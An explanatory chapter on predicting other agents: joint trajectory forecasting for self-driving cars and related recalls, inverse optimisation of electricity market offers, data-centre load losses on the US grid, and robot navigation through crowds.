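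A *joint* forecast assigns probabilities to combinations of paths. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the aim as consistent futures in which, for example, one road user yields while another proceeds. Assembling such futures from separate forecasts quickly becomes impractical. With six paths each, two road users have 36 combinations and eight have about 1.7 million. Waymo's sampling method avoids listing them because each sampled future includes all eight road users.

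Most models that forecast each road user separately still take everyone's past movements as input, so they can learn that A slows down when B is close. But they leave out the connection between what A will do and what B will do.

### The Waymo motion dataset

Joint forecasting needs recordings with many interactions and measures that reward forecasting both road users correctly. Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues released both in 2021 with *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*. They argued that existing datasets and measures had encouraged separate forecasts because they scored one road user at a time.

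Ettinger and colleagues' Waymo Open Motion Dataset has more than 100,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or 574 hours in total, from 1,750 kilometres of road in six American cities. They picked the scenes from a much larger collection by searching for events such as merges, lane changes and turns across traffic. In one scene, a car waits for a pedestrian to finish crossing before it turns. In another, a car pulls out only after an approaching car has begun to turn off.

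*Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how these datasets split each scene at a reference moment into a history that the forecaster receives and a future that it has to predict. In this dataset, the forecaster gets one second of history and has to predict the next eight seconds, compared with three to six in the earlier datasets. In the interactive part of the test, it predicts the joint movements of two road users. Both are vehicles in 77.5% of these scenes, 14.9% pair a vehicle with a pedestrian, and 7.6% pair a vehicle with a cyclist.

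The tracks come from software that processed the recordings afterwards, with more computing power than a car carries and with access to later frames. If something briefly hid a pedestrian, the software could use those frames to work out where the pedestrian had been. Researchers can therefore study behaviour without interference from sensor errors, but a car on the road has to forecast from worse data.

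### The strongest recent results

Zhou and colleagues won Waymo's 2025 contest for joint forecasts of two interacting road users. The table compares their method with Waymo's baseline (an older kind of neural network) and with the best result on each measure among the other entries in their comparison. All figures are averages over forecasts three, five and eight seconds ahead.

| | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate |
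|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's baseline | 1.91 m | 5.03 m | 77.5% |
| Best figure among the other entries | 0.92 m | 2.09 m | 41.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.77 m | 1.69 m | 37.8% |

The winning method halved the baseline's miss rate, but in more than a third of the encounters none of its six joint futures was close enough for both road users. When Zhou and colleagues forecast road users one at a time, their miss rate was only 12.4%. If two such forecasts failed independently, at least one would miss in about 23% of cases. The gap between that figure and the joint miss rate doesn't measure how much harder joint forecasting is, because the joint test used scenes chosen for their interactions and the six futures have to cover both road users' options.

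These are still the latest contest results. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company held no formal contest in 2026, though researchers can still submit to the leaderboards.

### More data and more computing power

The public dataset is small compared with what a company can record. Baniodeh and colleagues used nearly 60 million 30-second clips, or about 500,000 hours, of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They trained 84 networks, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable parameters, to find out how accuracy depends on network size and the amount of data and computation used in training.

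Their main measure was the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the move a road user really made. A move that had received a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that had received 0.9 adds 0.11. When the researchers increased network size and data together, the loss fell as a power law in the amount of computation C, towards a fixed floor:

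L(C) = a × Cᵇ + L∞

where b is negative. Language models follow a similar law. The floor L∞ may be the part of human behaviour that nobody could predict from these inputs, but Baniodeh and colleagues also consider other explanations, such as the limited detail of the inputs and the repeated use of the same data.

The best network size grew as C^0.63, where C is the amount of computation, and the best number of training examples grew as C^0.44. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore about 4.3 times as large and the best training set about 2.8 times as large. Baniodeh and colleagues summarise this as growing the network 1.5 times as fast as the data, which refers to the ratio of the exponents.

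The best forecasting networks were about 50 times smaller than the best language models for the same amount of computation. Their small size suits a car, which has limited hardware and little time to make a forecast. But they also need far more data per parameter, and Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that one reason is the number of examples needed to cover less common kinds of driving.

Several earlier studies had found that methods with more accurate forecasts did not necessarily drive better. Baniodeh and colleagues tested whether a lower loss improved driving by giving their networks a route and letting them control a car in simulation. Every tenth of a second, the network sampled 128 plans, chose one that was close to the others and made progress along the route, and carried out only the first tenth of a second of that plan. A 30-second run failed if the car caused a collision or travelled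 a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had.

The number of failures also fell steadily as training computation increased. Unlike the earlier comparisons, this one varied only scale, so it is good evidence that scale itself helps. It is weaker evidence about crashes, because the failures also included runs where the car was merely much slower than the human driver. Distance errors also fell, but Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their data don't establish a power law for them.

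### Crash rates on the road

Waymo's cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, 91% fewer that cause serious injuries, and 92% fewer that involve pedestrians, according to the company's figures in BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Such large reductions would be hard to achieve with poor forecasts of other road users. But they reflect the whole system, including sensors that cover every direction and a driver that never gets tired, so they don't show how much the forecasts contribute.

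Similar comparisons for other companies are mostly impossible, because crash rates can't be calculated without knowing how far the vehicles have driven. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), other operators publish few or no figures for this distance, and no national rule in the United States requires them to.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

A system that is safer than human drivers on average can still make a mistake that hardly any human driver would. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup truck backwards while driving straight ahead in a center lane meant only for turning. The pickup hung at an angle, partly in the traffic lane to the right.

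A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car came up behind the same pickup, which was still across both lanes, and struck it too. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, both collisions happened at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers.

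According to the recall report, the software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle if its rear wheels were turned sharply, so that it stayed at an angle to the vehicle towing it. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to the lasting mismatch between the directions the two vehicles were facing.

Waymo spoke to the regulator about the collisions four days after they happened. It began installing corrected software on 20 December and finished on 12 January 2024. In February, after further discussions with the regulator, Waymo's safety board decided that the collisions called for a formal recall. The recall covered 444 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

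Neither document explains how the network arrived at its forecast, but it plausibly relied on the pickup's heading, which is normally an excellent guide to where a vehicle will go next. The pickup, however, moved for minutes in a direction it wasn't facing. It also had no driver, and so no intention to infer. Its attachment to the tow truck was the useful fact, but the public Waymo dataset has no way to express this because it represents a vehicle as a box with a position, a heading and a speed.

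Two human drivers would probably not have made the same rare mistake within minutes of each other, because they would have separately learned to drive. Cars with identical software are likely to respond identically to the same scene, and the second car received no warning from the first car's collision. A fleet's errors can therefore cluster when an unusual situation lasts long enough for several of its cars to encounter it.

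### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

Official documents from 2025 and 2026 name a wrong prediction as a cause in two sets of cases, both involving Zoox. The robotaxi collision in Las Vegas in April 2025 led to a recall of 270 vehicles. The software had predicted with too much confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would keep coming. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars on the day of the collision. Two days later, after simulations confirmed that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, the company returned them to service in slower areas. All of them had new software within nine days.

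The other set of cases involved unnecessary braking. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) found that hard braking by Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, three of which caused injuries. Zoox said in its recall that its software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" or been too cautious. Making the software more cautious in general would not fix both problems, because a car that brakes for every possible conflict puts the people behind it at risk. The car needs accurate forecasts of when a conflict is coming.

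A larger investigation concerns Avride, whose cars carry Uber passengers in Dallas with a human operator in the driver's seat. NHTSA opened it in May 2026 after 16 crashes (*Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness*, 2026). In videos, the cars changed lanes into vehicles beside them, failed to slow down for vehicles entering their lane, and hit stationary objects. One crash allegedly caused a minor injury.

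Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August over faulty lane changes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the fault to software that could carry out inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". That could describe a wrong forecast of what a neighbouring vehicle would do, a failure to detect the vehicle, or a plan that left too little room. Avride's updates limited sideways manoeuvres and blocked lane changes when the software identified a possible conflict. This is closer to a safe-distance rule, and suggests that Avride did not rely on better forecasts alone.

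In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA reported that the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. NTSB, the US agency that investigates major transport accidents, also opened an investigation and had not determined the probable cause when it described the case. If the car could not see the child until the last moment, it had observed no earlier movement from which to predict the child's path. A careful driver in such a place can still expect that someone might appear, based on the school, the time of day and the parked cars.

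### Drivers who learned different conventions

A forecaster may also fail on normal behaviour if it learned from drivers with other habits. Hammond and colleagues tested this kind of mismatch in their experiment with American and Indian rules for emergency vehicles. GPT-4 generated examples of traffic situations with the correct response for each country, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on each country's examples.

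In each simulation, a version of GPT-4 that can process images described the scene in words. The two trained copies each received this description and chose an action without communicating with each other. The trained pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, far more often than untrained copies did.

The special training may have made the models less flexible, so a pair trained on the same convention would have been a better comparison. The models also chose their own actions rather than predicting each other's, so the experiment doesn't measure forecasting directly. But the same mechanism applies to forecasters. A forecaster trained only on American recordings, like those in the Waymo dataset, has seen drivers make way by moving right, and would probably predict the same in a country where they move left.

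More capable models would recognise a foreign convention more easily, but they would still have to detect or be told which convention the other driver is following. Hammond and colleagues conclude that agents can't always declare a convention when they first meet. Messages between vehicles would help if both had compatible equipment and enough time.

### Learned forecasts and explicit models of intention

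For ordinary traffic, learned forecasts have clear practical advantages over explicit methods, which calculate how a road user would act under each possible goal or objective. Nearly half of the scenes in the Waymo dataset contain more than 32 road users, but the game solver of Liu and colleagues was already too slow with seven cars. A network needs no list of objectives and no assumption that drivers are in equilibrium. It can learn habits that engineers did not think to specify, such as rolling slowly through a stop sign. The evidence for explicit methods comes mostly from simulations in which the other cars behave as the method assumes.

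Unusual situations are harder for both. The scaling results suggest that more data and larger networks will keep reducing errors, but under a power law each further reduction takes a larger increase in computation, and average loss barely reflects performance on events as rare as the towed pickup. An explicit model can do better when its assumptions still hold. For example, drivers will probably still want to avoid collisions at an unfamiliar kind of junction.

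But explicit models also have gaps. A goal recogniser would have estimated the destination that best explained the path of the pickup in Phoenix, and an inverse game would have estimated its objective. Either would have attributed an intention to a towed vehicle that had none. A model of towing would have predicted the motion well, but only if an engineer had thought to include one before the cars encountered the tow truck.

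Errors are easier to diagnose in explicit models than in neural networks. If an inverse game wrongly predicts that a driver will yield, an engineer can check the inferred destination and the inferred weight on keeping a distance to see which was wrong. A neural network's forecast depends on millions of parameters, few of which mean anything on their own.

The recall reports show how little explanation may be available in practice. Waymo's report on the towed pickup lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". Zoox gave the speed above which its forecasts were overconfident, and NHTSA's report on Avride refers to "scenario-dependent constraints". The companies may know more than they reported, but the descriptions mostly identify when the software goes wrong. That is enough to test a correction for that situation, but not to predict which other situations would cause the same error.

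Some designs try to combine the two approaches. Jain and colleagues' network must model motion through a driver's goal and a game solver, and INTraJ separates a road user's planned, or ideal, path from the adjustments they make in reaction to others. An engineer could therefore check whether an error in INTraJ's forecast began with the ideal path or the adjustment. However, the ideal path is itself a prediction. No sensor records the path a driver would have taken on an empty road, so an ideal path that looks reasonable may still not be the one the driver had in mind.

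## Power grids: inferring generators' offers and consumers' reactions

Wholesale electricity markets have published rules for deciding which generators run and what they earn, and their operators publish the resulting prices and schedules. An observer can therefore work backwards from public data to infer what a generator asked for its power, with less guesswork about the agents' objectives than in traffic. This works for agents whose choices affect prices, but not for large consumers that react to something other than price, as American grid operators found when data centres began to disconnect without warning.

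### How the market sets a price

In a *day-ahead market*, each generator offers power for every hour of the next day at a price it chooses. The market operator accepts the cheapest offers first until they cover the expected demand. The most expensive generator it needs is the *marginal* generator, whose offer sets the price for everyone, including generators that asked for less.

Offers are usually confidential. A generator that asks too much may sell nothing, but one that knows its rivals' offers can ask for slightly less than the next higher offer. Chen, Paschalidis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning from Past Bids to Participate Strategically in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets* that regulators are also interested in offers, because they look for suppliers that use their position to push prices up. Retailers buy power in advance for households, so they need to know how much those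 households will use at each price. The grid operator has to keep supply and demand equal at every moment, so it needs to know how both sides will react to faults as well as to prices.

### Working back from prices to offers

The market operator solves an optimisation problem to find the schedule that meets demand at the lowest total cost, given the offers. *Inverse optimisation* starts from the published schedule and prices and finds offers that would have produced them. It is simpler than an inverse game because only the market operator is optimising, and its objective is public.

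Each generator's output says something about its offer:

- If it runs at part of its capacity, its offer equals the price.
- If it runs at full capacity, its offer is at most the price.
- If it is available but does not run, its offer is at least the price.

Otherwise the market operator could have cut the total cost by moving some output from one generator to another.

Suppose a market has three 100 MW generators and no transmission line is ever full, so the whole market has one price. Generator A offers power at $20 per megawatt-hour, B at $35 and C at $90. The observer knows the capacities but not the offers.

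| Hour | Demand | Output of A, B, C | Price | What the observer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 MW | 100, 50, 0 | $35 | B = $35, A ≤ $35, C ≥ $35 |
| 2 | 80 MW | 80, 0, 0 | $20 | A = $20 |
| 3 | 190 MW | 100, 90, 0 | $35 | Nothing new |

After three hours, the observer knows the offers of A and B exactly, but only that C's is at least $35. More hours like these would add no information. If a heatwave then raises demand to 250 MW, C will set the price, and the observer can't tell whether it will be $40 or $90.

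The missing number, C's offer, is also the one B would most like to know. When demand is between 100 and 200 MW, B could raise its offer to just below C's and still sell the same amount. B could find C's offer by raising its own offer a little each day until C took its place, but it would lose sales that day.

### Recovering offers in larger markets

In real networks, transmission lines reach their capacity, so cheap power can't get to every customer. Prices then differ between locations, and several generators can be marginal at once. The same reasoning applies, except that the observer compares each generator's output with its local price.

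In 2013, Carlos Ruiz, Antonio Conejo and Dimitris Bertsimas used inverse optimisation to estimate rivals' offers in a market of this kind. Their method recovered the offers of generators that had been marginal at some point in the period studied. Liang and Dvorkin (2023) note in *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* that the method assumed the observer knew everything except the offers, and that it did not allow for errors in the data.

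Liang and Dvorkin's own method needs no map of the network. It records the local price in every hour when a generator ran at part of its capacity, and treats that price as an estimate of the generator's offer. It then combines the estimates, since offers shift with fuel prices and the weather. Averaging them is quick but sensitive to errors. In a small test with five generators, one generator's true offer was $25.45. When the researchers added errors of around $100 to 5% of the prices, the average rose to $29.17. Minimising absolute errors, which amounts to taking the median, gave $25.56.

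They then simulated 2,136 hours of the New York market, with 362 generators. Each generator divided its capacity into ten blocks and could offer each block at a different price.

| | Offer prices recovered | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Observer's model matches the market | 44% | 0.88% |
| Market has further rules, such as limits on how fast generators can change output | 36% | 3.47% |

The method recovered fewer than half of the offer prices, but those it recovered were accurate. In the first test, 53 generators were never marginal, including one that was too expensive to run. Their offers had no effect on market prices, so a better algorithm would not have found them. Most of the recovered offers were based on fewer than five hours of evidence. The study measured its errors against simulated offers, so it shows how much the method can extract from market prices but is weaker evidence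 of how steadily real generators bid.

A generator that learns how far it can raise its offer has a reason to raise it. Liang and Dvorkin suggest that market operators will need new safeguards against the abuse of market power if many generators adopt such methods.

Inverse optimisation can also reveal hidden features of the network. Birge, Hortacsu and Pavlin (2017) used it to infer transmission limits that the operator of the Midcontinent market in the United States does not disclose to participants. They assumed that the published data contained no errors. According to Hortacsu, prices calculated from the inferred limits were highly correlated with real prices under a wide variety of conditions. Knowing these limits helps an observer identify places where a generator faces little competition because power from elsewhere can't get through.

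### Offers are not costs

An offer is an action the generator chooses, and it may be higher than the cost of producing the power. An observer needs to know that cost to predict how the generator's offers will change with the price of gas or the number of competitors.

Suppose two identical suppliers meet a demand of 200 MW. Each chooses a starting price for its first megawatt and asks $0.10 more for each further megawatt. Its cost of producing each further megawatt rises at the same rate. Each produces 100 MW, and the market price is $50, so both must have started at $40.

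If one supplier raised its starting price by $1, the market price would rise by $0.50 and the supplier would sell 5 MW less. It would gain $50 an hour on its 100 MW and lose its profit on the 5 MW. The gain and the loss are equal in equilibrium, so the profit on the last megawatt must be $10 and its cost $40. The first megawatt costs $10 less than the last, or $30. An observer who mistook the offer for the cost would estimate the first megawatt's cost at $40.

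Chen, Paschalidis and colleagues use this reasoning to estimate suppliers' costs from past bids. They split the cost into a part that follows the public price of fuel and a part that does not, so the estimate remains useful when fuel prices change. In simulations, bids based on the estimated costs agreed well with bids based on the true ones. But the method assumes the suppliers were in equilibrium. If the suppliers in the example had bid their costs instead, the correct answer would have been $40.

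### A game fitted to Spanish prices

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, inferred a whole game from hourly Spanish prices and total demand. The players are resellers, who set prices for today and tomorrow, and consumers, who decide how much to buy on each day. The model does not include generators.

The method uses two competing programs. The first proposes objectives that would make the players' behaviour rational and adjusts the players' policies so that the game reproduces the recorded prices and demand. The second searches for a different action that would have served some player better.

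The fitted game predicted prices with half the mean squared error of ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, so its typical error was about 30% smaller. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the test period began in January 2018 and so overlapped the training data, which ran to December 2018 for both models. The game's result is also the best of five runs.

Better price forecasts are also weak evidence that the inferred objectives are right. Goktas and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method on simulated markets whose true parameters they knew. In markets where buyers valued goods in the same simple way as the consumers in the Spanish model, the method always recovered the buyers' budgets when their preferences were known. When it had to infer both budgets and preferences, it recovered the true values in only 12% of cases, even though the wrong values explained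 the buyers' choices almost perfectly.

### How consumers respond to price

Consumers rarely submit detailed offers, but an observer can infer something about what power is worth to them from how they react to its price. Suppose a group of households always uses at least 40 kW. It would use another 20 kW if the price were below 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, and 20 kW more below 8 cents. At 10 cents, the group uses 60 kW. An observer who doesn't know these thresholds can infer that the first extra block is worth at least 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and the second at most 10, so here too the observer gets limits instead of exact values.

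Saez-Gallego, Morales and colleagues (2016), in *A Data-Driven Bidding Model for a Cluster of Price-Responsive Consumers of Electricity*, fitted a model of this kind to data from 27 households in the north-western United States. In a 2006–2007 experiment, the households received a new price every fifteen minutes, and controllers and thermostats switched appliances on or off according to the price and the owners' preferences.

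The model estimates the value of each block of consumption, the minimum and maximum consumption, and how quickly consumption can rise or fall. These can all vary with temperature and the hour. A retailer could use the result as a bid in the wholesale market.

The researchers tested the model by predicting consumption 13 to 36 hours ahead, given the actual prices and weather. They compared it with a time-series model, which extrapolates from past consumption, prices and weather, and with a simpler inverse model whose limits on consumption stayed fixed through the day. The table gives the average percentage error.

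| Month | Time-series model | Inverse model with fixed limits | Full inverse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | 23.5% | 49.5% | 14.6% |
| December 2006 | 27.5% | 58.6% | 19.0% |
| March 2007 | 25.1% | 83.7% | 19.5% |

The full model clearly gave the best forecasts, but much of its accuracy came from using the hour and the temperature as inputs. Saez-Gallego and colleagues conclude that price was not the main driver of consumption. When one of their model's settings is high enough, the minimum and maximum consumption coincide and price has no effect. In September and March, the value that gave the best forecasts was close to that point. A retailer could therefore have an accurate forecast for ordinary days and still know little about how households would react to an unusually high price.

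### The data centres that left in 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line in the eastern United States, causing a permanent fault. Because many faults clear by themselves, the line's controls were set to reconnect it automatically, with three attempts at each end. Both ends made their first attempt together, causing one short circuit, and each of the four later attempts caused another. Including the original fault, the line had six faults in 82 seconds.

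The line's protection worked correctly and cleared every fault within 66 milliseconds. During each fault, local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. Over the same period, demand fell by about 1,500 MW, which operators had not expected. All of the lost demand came from data centres that no utility equipment had disconnected. This account comes from *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory standards for the grid.

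The data centres had switched to their own backup power. Most such sites have batteries that take over instantly when the voltage drops. In one common design, the site returns to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, and the operator sees only a brief dip in demand. In another design, a flywheel supplies power while a diesel engine starts, and staff usually have to switch the site back by hand.

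NERC learned from the owners that some sites also count disturbances. Typically, three voltage dips within a minute cause the whole site to switch to backup power until someone reconnects it.

| Voltage dip | Seconds after the first dip | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | Both ends reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | One end reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | Other end reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | One end reconnects |
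| 6 | 81.7 | Other end reconnects |

About 1,260 MW of load disconnected at the third dip and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's reconnection attempts and the counting scheme. With the typical setting, the sites would probably have stayed connected if the third dip had come more than a minute after the first.

When a grid loses a large amount of demand, excess generation raises the frequency and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. The frequency reached 60.047 Hz, above the normal 60 Hz, and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators switched off equipment that supports it. Neither rise was dangerous, but operators had planned for suddenly losing large generators, not this much demand.

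### The second wave in 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia out of service. Data centres using 2,970 MW switched to backup power, according to PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, and Dominion Energy, the local utility. The loss was more than twice as large as in a similar event on 17 February 2025, which removed about 1,500 MW from the same part of the state.

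Their departure raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 MW, to leave as well. In all, PJM's demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or by nearly 4%. This drop was slightly less than the two groups' combined demand. Operators cut generation and brought the voltage down, and the balance between supply and demand returned to its permitted range in nine minutes, well within the thirty allowed by the applicable standard.

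To predict the second wave, an operator would have needed to know not only about the fault but also how the first group would react to low voltage, how much the voltage would rise when they disconnected, and how other sites would react to the rise. The review of the 2024 event mentions no second wave, even though the voltage rose then too. A model fitted to that event might therefore have predicted the first wave in 2026 but missed the second.

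The size of both waves also depended on how many sites had similar settings. Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied the same reference designs from campus to campus. Similar equipment responded to the same event in the same way, as did the two Waymo cars that struck the same towed pickup.

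### A known goal and an unknown reaction rule

The data centres were obviously trying to keep their computers running, and they did so by switching to backup power. But that goal is compatible with staying on battery for a tenth of a second, leaving the grid for hours after the third dip, and leaving when the voltage is too high. Savalia points out that moving to battery costs a site almost nothing, while losing power to the computers is very expensive. A cautious setting therefore makes sense for the site, whatever its effect on the grid.

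The operators needed to know the reaction rule: which voltages trigger a transfer, how long they must last, how many disturbances the site tolerates, and when it returns to the grid. Inferring the sites' objectives from their electricity use would not have supplied these numbers. A model like that of Saez-Gallego and colleagues might have predicted how much power a site would use at a given price, but price played no part in the site's decision to disconnect.

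Normal operation gave no evidence of the rule either. A site with a counting scheme and an otherwise identical site without one behave in the same way when the voltage is steady, and also after one dip or two. Years of such observations would leave an observer's belief about which kind of site it was watching exactly where it started. The problem is the same as with generator C, whose offer stayed hidden until demand was high enough to need it. (An observer that had never thought of a counting scheme would not even have had that possibility on its list.)

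The 2024 event revealed that such schemes existed but not every site's settings, and knowing a setting doesn't change it. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said after the 2026 event that the fault had cleared normally and that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid".

### Asking for the rule, recording it or assuming the worst

Grid companies can't learn the reaction rule from ordinary observation, so the most direct remedy is to ask the owners for it. In its review of the 2024 event, NERC recommended that grid companies require *dynamic models* of large consumers before connecting them. These models specify how a site's demand changes just after a disturbance, so planners can simulate faults and estimate how much demand each one would remove. NERC also advised grid companies to consider these losses when they set up automatic reconnection, to watch for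 them during faults, and to agree how quickly sites may return.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its "essential actions" level, with responses due by 3 August. According to Savalia's article in POWER Magazine, NERC asks planners to collect the settings of sites' backup power systems and models of the devices that can disconnect them. NERC also asks for the voltage and timing at which sites reconnect, and how fast their demand can rise and fall.

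Owners may not know how their equipment will behave in every case, so measurements are still necessary. Savalia says data centres will have to install fault recorders and share their records of the voltage and the site's response during a disturbance. He also expects engineers to raise and lower the voltage by 10% while the computers are running, which would provide evidence that normal operation doesn't. But the voltage fell by 60% to 75% during the 2024 dips, so a 10% test wouldn't show how a site reacts to a severe fault.

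When a site's settings are in doubt, planners can assume an unfavourable rule. In its guidance, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, tells them to assume that the site disconnects if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for at least 20 milliseconds, and stays off for the rest of the simulation. All six dips in 2024 would have met this condition. Planners using this assumption would have placed the loss at the first dip instead of the third and counted sites that in fact returned at once, but they would have known that a large loss was possible. The assumption also gives owners a reason to disclose the real rule, because planners will use a better figure if the owner can justify it.

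### Ride-through standards

Regulators can also prescribe part of the reaction rule. A *ride-through standard* specifies the disturbances during which equipment must stay connected. Wind and solar plants are an earlier example, since their electronics used to disconnect during minor faults. PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for these plants in 2019, and Savalia notes that the plants later came under mandatory standards.

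Texas has moved fastest on rules for data centres. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*, reported the state regulator's approval in July, and the rules took effect on 1 August. They cover voltage, frequency and how a site returns to normal use, since a sudden return of demand can also disturb the grid. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, says a draft paper from a NERC working group recommends the Texas rules as a baseline for the rest of the country.

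National rules are at an earlier stage. Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to write standards for "computational loads", a category that includes data centres and cryptocurrency mines. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) requires the first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for the next ones by 1 March 2027. Before the order, these sites were not subject to NERC's standards.

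The first standards passed their final ballot in October. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported that they would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. An earlier draft of the criteria for registering sites used 20 MW and 60 kilovolts. The higher thresholds spare smaller sites the paperwork, but many small sites with the same settings could still cause a large combined loss.

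*NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November. NERC's standards still needed FERC's approval at the start of December 2026. Even once approved, they will not require data centres to ride through a fault. PJM expects NERC to add minimum requirements for voltage and frequency in 2027.

The first evidence on whether such requirements work will probably come from Texas. Cooper (2026), in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, wrote in November that the first sites built to the Texas standard were about to start operating. Cooper, who runs ON.energy, a vendor with an interest in the subject, presents these sites as proof that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing development. The sites show that developers can build to the standard, but we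 will know whether they stay connected only after a serious fault nearby.

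## Planning while another agent's intention is uncertain

Grid planners who don't know how a data centre will react to a fault can assume the worst, but a car that did this with every cyclist and pedestrian would hardly move. If it always acted on the most likely intention instead, it would eventually hit someone. An observer that must act before it knows another agent's intention needs a way to find a course between these extremes.

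### Weighing each intention by its cost

The usual rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. For an action *a* and possible intentions θ,

expected cost of a = Σ P(θ) × cost(a, θ)

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist. The observer estimates a 0.75 probability that the cyclist will ride straight on, 0.22 that they will move out a little to avoid a drain, and 0.03 that they will turn across the car's path. The table gives penalties in seconds of delay and counts a crash as 1,000 seconds.

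| Car's action | Straight on (0.75) | Moves out (0.22) | Turns across (0.03) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake now | 0 | 5 | 1,000 | 31.1 |
| Follow for a few seconds | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Stop | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12.0 |

Overtaking is the best response to the most likely intention, but it has the highest expected loss, nearly all of it from the 3% chance of a crash. With these losses, overtaking is the best choice only if the probability of the cyclist turning across is below about one in 400. The observer therefore needs to estimate small probabilities well enough to tell 3% from 0.1%. Someone also has to decide how bad a crash is. If a crash counted as only 50 seconds, overtaking would be the best choice.

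### The freezing robot problem

Comparing plans doesn't help much if every way forward looks dangerous. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rejects every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours even though people are walking through the same crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the "freezing robot" problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can lack a good route through a crowd even if it perfectly predicts each individual's movement. Each additional person takes up part of a fixed floor area, so the best route through the remaining space keeps getting worse. Uncertainty about where people will go can only reduce the free space further. The further ahead a robot looks, the larger the area in which each person might be, and after a few seconds these areas can cover the whole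 floor. Many researchers tried to reduce this uncertainty by predicting individual people more accurately.

For example, three people walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 2.4 metres wide. The people and the robot are each half a metre wide. If the people are evenly spaced, they leave four gaps of 22.5 centimetres, and the robot can't fit through any of them. If they move closer together, they leave a single gap of up to 90 centimetres. A planner that treats people as moving obstacles can't find this route, because the gap opens only when people respond to the robot.

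### Predicting that people will make room

Trautman and Krause's solution was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together. Their model starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every time step:

1 − α exp(−d² / 2h²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets the safety margin, and α sets how strongly the model discourages closeness. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when *d* = 0, 0.40 when *d* = *h*, and 0.99 when *d* = 3*h*. This makes combinations in which everyone shifts slightly much more likely than those in which two people collide. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the first step of its own path, and repeats the calculation with new observations.

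Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that everyone will give way to the robot, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, the robot and the people adjust to each other. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations eventually outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method over about three months in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The robot had to cross six metres among people fetching food. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted these runs as unsafe.

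| How the robot was controlled | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without cooperation | 126 | 63% |
| Cooperation, one known goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Cooperation, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |
| Human with a remote control | 85 | 0% |

Without a model of cooperation, the robot tended to creep along the walls and could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. A simpler planner drove straight ahead and slowed for anyone in the way. It was safe by design but made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

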